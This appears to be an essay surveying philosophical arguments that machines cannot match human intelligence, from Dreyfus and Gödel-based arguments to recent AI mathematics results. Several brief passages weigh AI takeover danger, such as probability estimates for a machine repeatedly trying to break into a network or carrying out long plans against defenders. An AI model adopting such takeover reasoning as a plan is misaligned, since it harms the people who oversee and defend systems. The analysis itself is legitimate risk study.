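This is a good criticism of anyone who tries to prove that machines have minds. But Feser goes further and says we already know they don't, because engineers designed them to mimic. He compares AI to the stage magic of Penn and Teller. However good the tricks become, nobody wonders whether they are real magic, because the magicians use sleight of hand and illusion. He says programs respond to the physical form of words, which usually goes along with their meaning, so the output resembles what a person would write. When users get a program to make a mistake, developers can add data or improve the algorithm, and the result is "a more convincing simulation".

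The magic comparison doesn't suit every task. A conjuror only appears to saw an assistant in half, and the trick would fail if the audience could walk round the box, but a program can actually find a weakness in a bank's software. Pyrite is also a bad model for a perfect imitation, because it has only about a quarter of gold's density and a miner can tell the two apart with a set of scales. Feser offers no such test for understanding.

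One commenter on Feser's post asked whether he thought there was any specific behaviour that computers could never produce because it requires intelligence. Another reader answered on Feser's behalf that the quality of the simulation wasn't the point. If so, his argument is compatible with a machine that mimics a brilliant strategist well enough to beat every real one.

Alfredo Vannacci makes a more modest case in his *Nature* letter *AI and the human mind* (2026). He says that Chen and his co-authors compare people and LLMs by their outputs, as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Nobody fully knows how people produce intelligent behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. Engineers built LLMs, which are known to work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism explains what LLMs do, so the explanation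 doesn't need to include understanding. He leaves open the possibility of AGI, but says that showing it would take behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for.

This is a demanding standard, and perhaps no machine could meet it. Everything a computer does has a cause in its hardware and software, so a complete enough account of the mechanism would always explain the behaviour. Neuroscience may one day explain human behaviour equally well, and few people would then conclude that humans had never understood anything. Vannacci could reply that humans would still be the standard case from which the word "understanding" gets its meaning. But "it predicts the next piece of text" is also a thin explanation. It describes the task on which developers trained the model, but it gives little information about what the network came to compute to do that task well, and none about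 how well the model can plan.

Functionalism underlies much of this dispute. It holds that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, regardless of what it is made of. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* commentary's claim to this theory. Functionalists think the right organisation is enough for a mind, while Searle and Feser think something would still be missing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains in the Long Now Foundation's *Life Intelligence Consciousness* that the most extreme critics would call a model a simulacrum no matter what it did. This is a fair criticism in a debate about minds, and it also means that these critics have no grounds for predicting that a model will fail at anything.

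Some writers are harder to classify. Fokas (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence reach human thought?*, accepts "the ability to accomplish complex goals" as a suitable definition of intelligence for machines but says it misses the essence of human thought, including subjective experience. The argument about danger depends only on the part he accepts. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that LLM output is often indistinguishable from a competent person's, but holds that some human capabilities depend on having a living, mortal body and perhaps on consciousness affecting what people do. If consciousness does affect what people do, a machine without it should perform worse or behave differently on some task, and the claim can be tested once someone specifies that task.

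### Dreyfus on skill and background knowledge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, attacked the AI research of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most researchers then hoped to build intelligence out of facts and explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that people mostly act on know-how, which is different from knowing facts. A cyclist keeps her balance without consulting a rule, and most cyclists couldn't state one.

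Adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to judge when each rule applies. "Keep a safe distance from the car in front" means a different distance on a motorway than in a traffic jam. A second rule could set a distance for each set of conditions, but the driver would then have to judge what the conditions were, and any rule for doing that would also need judgment to apply. People avoid this regress because they already have a feel for the situation. Dreyfus thought this feel came from having a body, needs and a place in a shared way of life, which make some things stand out and others go unnoticed.

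In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill in five stages, from the novice who follows rules to the expert who sees what to do. They reported a chess experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an International Master, had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. The brothers inferred that his chess couldn't depend on conscious calculation, since the sums were taking up all his attention. One player in one series of games is weak evidence, but the general finding that experts rely heavily on recognising patterns has held up well.

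Dreyfus also made fun of the programs that answered questions about restaurants. They could answer whether the customer had eaten the hamburger, but not whether the waitress had walked forwards or backwards to the table, because nobody had written that down. The failure was real and lasted for decades. Today's LLMs answer such questions easily, although nobody has given them a list of such facts.

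Dreyfus's argument was strongest against programs made of rules. He recognised that neural networks are different, because they learn from examples and don't need anyone to state the rules. In the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he argued instead that any set of examples can be extended to new cases in many ways, and that a network would extend it as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and bodily experience. Critics of LLMs still make this prediction about new cases. The Conversation's article on human intelligence gives a developmental version, in which infants first learn through touch, movement and imitation, and abstract reasoning later builds on this.

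Human infants do learn this way, but other learners might not have to. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence requires grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they stand for. A body provides grounding, but in their view other things could too. They define intelligence by motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that an agent without a body could have all four. For instance, a program that controls a chemical plant can learn from the plant's readings what happens when it opens a valve.

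Chen and his co-authors cite Stephen Hawking, whose illness left him communicating mainly through text and a synthetic voice without making him less intelligent. But Hawking had two decades of ordinary bodily experience before he fell ill, so his case shows only that people can do without most movement once they have learned. Even if Dreyfus were right that machines need a body to learn, developers could build robots. His argument counts against a machine that learns only from text, and it would support a permanent human lead only if no artificial body could ever be close enough to a human one.

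### Denning on context and culture

Peter Denning's argument in *Turing's Mistake* resembles Dreyfus's but leads to a flat prediction about LLMs. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he says machine learning can't capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. His main evidence on common sense is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down what everybody knows. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, which Denning says still weren't enough to make expert systems into experts.

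The representation problem, as Denning calls it, is the difficulty of encoding knowledge that people can use but can't explain. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully but can't tell a pupil how. Context adds to the difficulty because whether a remark is sarcastic or sincere depends on earlier conversations, which depended on still earlier ones. Denning calls this pattern "endless and fractal". He concludes that larger neural networks won't acquire culture and that LLMs won't produce thought indistinguishable from a human's.

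Cyc shows that people can't write down everything they know, but a machine may still be able to learn such knowledge from examples. Nobody can say how they recognise a friend's face, yet face-recognition software works because its developers supplied photographs instead of instructions. Denning seems to accept this when he says that neural networks will form their own tacit knowledge, which people won't be able to read. If so, a computer can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words, and the remaining question is which knowledge it can acquire and how well it can use it.

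His prediction about Turing's test already looks doubtful after GPT-4.5's success with the San Diego judges. He could fairly answer that a short chat with a stranger requires little shared history, and that a conversation lasting weeks would be harder to fake. His further claim that a robot violinist couldn't grasp how the musician feels repeats Jefferson's objection, which no performance could disprove.

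### Marcus and his co-authors on statistical approximation

Dreyfus and Denning say machines can't have real understanding, while Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro say only that they don't have it yet. Their reply to Chen and his co-authors, under the heading "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence", is about the systems of early 2026. They argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour, and that the difference becomes apparent when conditions change.

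Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons then sorted pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond what the birds had learned. They are probably right, but the pigeons could still sort the new pictures. The United States Coast Guard later trained pigeons to spot coloured floats at sea from a helicopter, and the birds did so better than the crew.

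Researchers asked people and LLMs to rate the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the input described the matter as uncertain. An average score would have hidden this difference. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* offers a way to describe such cases, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps it uses to solve it. A machine can match people in the first without matching them in the second. The argument about danger concerns whether machines can solve the same problems as people, but a difference in the steps may be a sign of future failures.

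Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economic estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of output for given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weaker support because it is a forecast, and because firms' gains from a tool depend on cost, regulation and habit as well as on what the tool can do.

The table lists the failures that follow from these arguments, with results that would count against each.

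| Predicted failure | Who predicts it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled movement in unfamiliar surroundings | Dreyfus | A robot cooks a meal in a kitchen it has never seen, about as well as a visiting person would |
| Knowing which facts matter when nobody has listed them | Dreyfus | A system answers questions about odd everyday situations, written after its training, as sensibly as people do |
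| Expert performance that nobody can put into words | Denning | Listeners who can't see the player rate a robot violinist as highly as a virtuoso |
| Judging tone, tact and humour from context | Denning | A system tells sarcasm from sincerity in new conversations as often as people from the same culture do |
| Passing for a human in thought | Denning | Experienced judges can't identify the machine after days of conversation |
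| Coping with new or reworded problems | Marcus and co-authors | Scores hold up when testers change the wording, add irrelevant details or set new kinds of problem |
| Knowing when it doesn't know | Marcus and co-authors | Of the answers a system gives with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent are right, even when evidence is thin |
| Reasoning over long tasks | Marcus and co-authors | A system completes projects that take skilled people weeks, as often as they do |
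| Working without human help | Marcus and co-authors | Given only a broad goal, a system sets its own tasks and finds and corrects its own mistakes |

Some of these predictions matter more to the danger than others. A machine that plays the violin badly could still take control of a power grid, and one that can't cook could hire someone who can. Failure at long tasks or new problems would seriously handicap a machine in any conflict with people, and a poor ear for tone would make it less persuasive. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against the prediction about new problems, but its much lower score without the memory-keeping harness somewhat supports the prediction about human help.

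### Whether reliable performance requires understanding

Many critics think their claims about minds and their claims about behaviour go together, because understanding makes performance reliable in new situations. A student who has memorised the steps of a method without understanding why it works can't adapt it to an unfamiliar problem. On this view, a machine without understanding may do well for a long time and then fail without warning, most likely when conditions are unusual and the stakes are high.

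The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this case in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. The network had learned a real pattern in its training photographs, but that pattern would be little help in diagnosing a lesion photographed without a ruler. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors mention medical models with a similar fault, which stayed accurate even when testers withheld information the models should have needed.

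Mitchell's other example is a school arithmetic problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't change the total, and found that models did much worse on problems altered in this way. Those models are now old, and newer ones may not make the same mistake. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who is not an AI sceptic, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

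Sutskever has also argued that accurate prediction forces a network to learn how the world works. For example, following the plot of a detective novel helps in predicting the murderer's name on the last page. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning disagree, and wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Even if they are right, their claim applies only to systems trained on language alone, and LeCun himself works on machines that learn in other ways.

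The critics are right that a student who understands differs from one who has memorised. The student who understands has a working model of what causes what, so she can tell which changes to a problem matter. A machine with such a model would ignore the ruler and the small kiwis. Searle said machines lack something else. The man in his room answers new questions as well as a native speaker, so the rule book already contains whatever makes answers reliable, yet Searle says there is still no understanding. "Understanding" here can mean either a grasp of meaning that might make no difference to behaviour or a model of causes that makes behaviour reliable.

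Some critics say that programs can never understand, and that reliable performance requires understanding. These claims support a permanent human lead only if "understanding" means the same thing in both. Searle's argument, if it works, shows that programs lack understanding in the first sense, while Mitchell's examples show that some networks lacked the kind needed for reliable performance. Neither rules out a machine that has this second kind. Experiments like Apple's can test whether a given machine has it, using problems that the machine's developers haven't seen.

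Unreliability also gives people only limited protection, because a machine can try repeatedly. Suppose a machine succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts to break into a network. If the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences, it has a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten tries. The chance is lower in practice, because the machine may repeat the same mistake and a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

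Reliability matters much more in a long plan where every step has to work. A machine that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step plan only 37 per cent of the time, unless it can notice and repair its errors. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes the plan 90 per cent of the time. If the critics are right about present systems, attacks that a machine can easily repeat pose a greater near-term danger than long campaigns against people who are fighting back.

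## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Critics such as Dreyfus and Denning named particular tasks that they expected machines to fail. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas tried to prove that any machine must fail at something a person can do. A sound proof would apply even to machines nobody has thought of yet, which is what the impossibility claim requires. Lucas based his argument on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

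### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of starting assumptions, called axioms, together with rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so exact that a clerk or a computer could check every step of a proof without knowing what the symbols mean. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction lets you prove any statement, including 2 + 2 = 5.

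Many mathematicians had hoped to find a consistent system that could settle every question about whole numbers. Gödel showed that there isn't one. He gave each formula a code number, which turned statements about formulas into statements about numbers. "Formula 5,812 has no proof in this system" then becomes a long but ordinary claim about arithmetic, and the system can express it. Gödel found a way to construct a formula that makes this claim about its own code number. In effect, it reads:

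G: "G has no proof in this system."

Suppose the system proved G. Once formulas and proofs are numbered, checking a proof is arithmetic, so the system could also prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, G therefore has no proof in it. This is what G states, so G is true.

Every consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic therefore leaves some true statement unproved. Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new sentence of the same kind. Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, follows from the first. The system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G", so a proof of its own consistency would give it a proof of G, which the first theorem rules out.

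### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied the theorem to minds. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine follows definite rules from definite starting information, so its possible outputs correspond to the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that matched a human mind would have to be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that this machine can never produce as true.
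4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and since this applies to any machine, no machine is equal to a mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but Lucas would then find the new machine's own Gödel sentence. He compared the dispute to a game in which the engineer moves first by presenting a particular machine and Lucas replies by finding its Gödel sentence. Building in a routine that kept adding Gödel sentences forever wouldn't help the engineer, because the routine would have to follow a finite rule, and the machine that included it would have a Gödel sentence too.

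The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that if the argument works, a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human is impossible even in principle. Some philosophers distrusted it from the start. C. H. Whiteley, in his reply *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called it "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He suggested a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently agree is true. Few people would conclude from this that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

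### Whether a person can see that G is true

Step 4 is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement as well as any person can. To assert G itself, a person must also know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

People have good reasons to trust a short list of axioms about whole numbers. But Chalmers (1995) observes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a system capturing everything a person can work out might be as complicated as a brain, and he sees no reason to think that anyone could tell whether it was consistent just by examining it. If people were machines of this sort, they could not recognise their own Gödel sentences as true, so their failure to notice a limit is no evidence that they have none. In 1967 the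 philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that Lucas had shown at most that if he was a machine, he couldn't know which one.

Lucas had seen this difficulty and replied that Gödel's second theorem only rules out a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, while a mind can rely on informal reasons. He argued that people have to assume they are basically consistent to think at all, so it is reasonable for them to say that they are.

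This may be reasonable, but a machine could also treat its own consistency as a well-supported guess, since Gödel's theorem limits only what a system can prove. Lucas considered a similar proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers, who imagined a machine that adopted unproved statements and dropped any that led to contradictions. Lucas answered that the rules for choosing the guesses would form a system with its own Gödel sentence. But the system is guaranteed to be unable to produce that sentence only if the whole system is consistent, and nobody expects all of a machine's guesses to be consistent.

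### Whether a machine has to be consistent

Step 2 is also open to doubt, because people contradict themselves. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that humans might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem wouldn't apply to them. Turing had already made a related point in a 1947 lecture, when he said that if people expect a machine to be infallible, it can't also be intelligent.

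Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, rather than part of how people reason. People withdraw one of two conflicting claims when they notice the conflict, while an inconsistent system would assert anything. He also rejected the idea of a machine with a rule against stating contradictions. He considered this special pleading, because the machine would accept a form of argument in one case and reject it in another only to avoid a contradiction.

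His own example partly undermines this reply. He mentions that the intuitive theory of sets, which was rooted in common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. Mathematicians had reasoned with it without asserting that 2 + 2 = 5, because nobody draws every consequence of their beliefs. When they found the contradictions, they repaired the theory. A machine could carry a hidden inconsistency in the same way and repair it on discovery.

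In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing also pointed out that a person who stumps one machine has won only a "petty triumph", since another machine might answer correctly. Lucas didn't dispute this, but said the debate was not about "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same". That is a large concession if the question is whether machines will overtake people.

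### Penrose's versions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose first learned the details of Gödel's theorem in a lecture course at Cambridge in 1952–53, and it turned him against the view that the mind is a computer. He revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), where he applied it to mathematicians as a community instead of to one person. Suppose they all relied on the same algorithm to decide which arguments to accept. If they knew and trusted it, they could see that its Gödel sentence was true, although the algorithm couldn't prove it. Penrose thought an algorithm too complicated for them to understand would conflict with how mathematicians work, since they break every proof into steps that anyone trained can see are right.

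But the steps of a proof can be simple even if the process for recognising them is complex. A child can see that a square has four corners without knowing how the visual system works.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose stated his conclusion more carefully: human mathematicians don't use an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning one that proves only truths. Chalmers agrees, but this leaves open that mathematicians use a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound. Penrose argued that if people saw such an algorithm set out as axioms and rules, they would recognise each axiom as true and each rule as valid. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain or a neural network doesn't consist of neat axioms and rules. Logicians can find a set of axioms and rules that gives the same results, but these might be as hard to understand as the original program.

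Chalmers found another argument in *Shadows of the Mind* more interesting, and complained that it was buried at the back of a chapter. Penrose (1996) restated it in his reply to critics. In outline, a mathematician reasons as follows about a proposed formal system F:

1. Suppose that F contains every method of proof open to people. For short, "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F", must be sound too, because adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound.
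3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain everything I can work out from that assumption.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The advantage of this version is that F's soundness follows from the mathematician's trust in her own methods and the assumption that she is F, so nobody has to inspect F to establish it. Chalmers thought this version avoided the obvious flaws in Lucas's argument.

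He objected to the trust itself, because a reasoner who is completely certain that she is sound will contradict herself when she considers the sentence H, "I do not believe H". She sees that if she believed H, she would know that she believed it, so she would have to deny H and contradict herself. Since she is certain that she is sound, she concludes that she doesn't believe H. That conclusion is H itself, so she now believes H and has contradicted herself. In symbols, where B(H) means "I believe H", the contradiction comes from combining H ↔ not B(H) with certainty that one never believes a contradiction.

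By this reasoning, any mind that is completely certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction, even if it isn't a machine. Penrose was therefore wrong to blame the contradiction on the assumption that the reasoner is F. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose answered that this problem arises only if the reasoner can have beliefs about any subject. He limited his argument to statements of the form "this computation will never finish", and H isn't one of them. To show that self-trust can be harmless within this limit, he described a reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true and knows that it does so.

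The example shows that Chalmers's contradiction doesn't affect every possible reasoner. But the reasoner in the example never makes a mistake because Penrose stipulated that it wouldn't, and no computer could do what it does. The dispute is about whether human mathematicians have this kind of justified certainty. Someone who thinks people are machines can say that mathematicians trust their methods for good reasons but might still be wrong.

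Penrose agreed that mathematicians make mistakes, but replied that they can correct them and judge them against an ideal standard that he thinks no algorithm captures. He finds it hard to explain how computers could aim at such a standard. But people can approach a standard they never fully meet, and a machine that corrected many of its errors could do the same.

Penrose also finds it hard to believe that natural selection produced an algorithm sophisticated enough for advanced mathematics, since such skill was no use to early humans. He thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability isn't computational. Selection may well have favoured a general ability, but one that evolved for hunting, toolmaking and dealing with other people could be computational and still turn out to be useful for mathematics.

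### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued from his theorems that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. The problems he had in mind were about whether equations have solutions in whole numbers.

Gödel was inclined to believe that the mind surpasses any machine, but he didn't claim to have proved it. According to Penrose, Gödel couldn't rule out a "theorem-proving machine" with the same mathematical powers as people. People might even discover one by experiment, although they could never be certain it was sound. Penrose accepts that such a machine is logically possible but considers it very far-fetched.

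### What the argument would show about capability

If Lucas's argument were sound, it would show that each machine fails to recognise at least one truth, its own Gödel sentence. Lucas himself called this question "niggling" and accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect. A machine with only this weakness could still be a superintelligence.

The weakness would also be very hard to exploit, because the Gödel sentence of an AI system has to include a description of the system. If a neural network has 100 billion adjustable values and each takes five digits to write down, that description fills about 170 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. People would need a machine to help them read it, and proving the system wrong about its Gödel sentence wouldn't stop it from running a company or breaking into a bank.

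Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might stop being predictable from its parts, begin to have "a mind of its own" and answer its Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. This definition preserves his claim that no machine can equal a mind, but it doesn't support a permanent human lead, because nothing in the argument prevents the new mind from surpassing its makers.

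Gödel's theorem also puts very little ordinary mathematics out of a machine's reach. Mathematicians could in principle write almost all their published proofs as derivations in one standard formal system, and a machine that searches for proofs in that system could find any of them, given enough time. The obstacle is time, because the number of possible derivations grows enormously with their length, though people seem to avoid most of this search by having good ideas.

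Penrose's claim about understanding goes further than Lucas's. If mathematicians rely on something no computer has whenever they grasp the idea behind a proof, and not only when they deal with Gödel sentences, we might expect machines to struggle with any mathematics that needs new ideas.

### From olympiad problems to open problems

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as the contestants did, and no internet or other tools. OpenAI ran the test itself, but three former medallists graded the proofs. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said such problems were too hard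 for AI to solve in real time.

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI used a model still in training, with some help from human experts, and thought it had probably solved five or six. Other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of those proofs.

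Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, rose even faster. The best system solved about 5 per cent of the problems when the tier was launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problems between the two tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise. The people who wrote these problems already know the answers. AI has also been tested on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that were still open, and solved two in a run with a fixed budget.

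On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, since nobody can judge its success rate from selected successes.

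Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and thought only seven were relevant.

By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but worries about the results without a Lean proof. Opinions on the writing differ. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University says he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical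 Catholic University of Chile found that those he read were better at citing other people's work.

### How far mathematicians have checked the largest claims

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the theorem is the one its author announced. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says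 its models may have found two different proofs.

Three more claims followed on 26 October. One was a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns rotating a needle in as little space as possible. Mathematicians had already proved it for up to three dimensions, and Hong Wang of New York University had won a Fields Medal a few months earlier for the three-dimensional case.

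Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Most computer scientists believed it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are examining the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that by 7 November there was also a claimed disproof from Anthropic, but the experts had not yet given their verdict.

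OpenAI's third claim was that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Proving this is part of another million-dollar problem. A committee of five physicists found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed, but that the proof lacks proper credit for the earlier work it rests on. Peter Woit of Columbia University disputes its importance, arguing in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof.

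The newest large claim concerns multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for grids with n rows, and researchers have spent decades looking for the smallest possible exponent. In October, OpenAI claimed that methods can get as close to an exponent of 2.25 as anyone likes, and in a paper of 24 November it claimed that none can do better. Kasanmascheff notes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the answer is 2, so at least one of the two answers is wrong.

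Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one step of OpenAI's proof would, if correct, solve a separate problem, open since the early 1970s, about how large a circuit must be to check a list for duplicates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI hadn't mentioned this result and that Zamir couldn't tell whether anyone at the company had noticed it. The result was still unconfirmed in early December.

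Even if several of these claims fail, the results that have survived checking make it hard to argue that research mathematics needs something no computer has. A defender of Penrose could reply that the machines are extending ideas that people had first. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, is still open, and Witten knows of no comparable work for a machine to build on. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a machine found one, that would be strong evidence against Penrose, but failure would only weakly support him, since no person has solved the problem either.

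## The argument that human behaviour cannot be modelled or learned

Lucas and Penrose looked for the limits of machines in mathematics, but two newer arguments concern everyday human behaviour, such as keeping up a conversation or dealing with a surprise. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain a good enough mathematical model of this behaviour, so no program can reproduce it. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five co-authors argue that no machine could learn it from examples in a realistic amount of time. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a kind of computation, which Landgrebe and Smith deny.

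### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith began with conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine that masters human dialogue in full generality, though they expected programs to be useful in restricted settings. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extended the argument to intelligence as a whole. It came out in August 2022, only a few months before ChatGPT, as Hastings (2024) notes in *In Our Own Image*, her introduction to a set of papers about the book. In October 2026, a year after the second edition, they restated the argument and answered objections to it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). In outline, it runs:

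1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system is one, such as a living body or an economy, in which the parts change one another as they interact, energy flows in from outside, and the range of possible states doesn't stay fixed. A mechanical clock is complicated, but a few equations describe what it will do, and Landgrebe and Smith would call it a logic system. A conversation has some features of a complex system, because each remark changes the context for the next and may change what the speakers are trying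 to achieve.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that faster computers wouldn't help, because without an adequate model there is nothing suitable to run on them. The usual reply that computing power keeps growing therefore doesn't answer their argument.

In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith say that a machine can emulate the human mind only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. They now describe LLMs as partial models too, good at producing mostly correct syntax. But forecasting programs leave out most of what happens in the atmosphere and still predict tomorrow's weather better than an unaided person can. A partial model can therefore outperform people at a task, so the comparison with forecasting doesn't support a permanent human lead.

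### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The formal core of the argument is that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a fair die 10,000 times will get an average of about 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who roll once each. Landgrebe and Smith use the example of a bottle of water at rest in perfect equilibrium. Over time, every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so the history of one molecule is a guide to all of them. Shaking or heating the bottle destroys this property.

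They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, which suggests that players gain 5 per cent a round.

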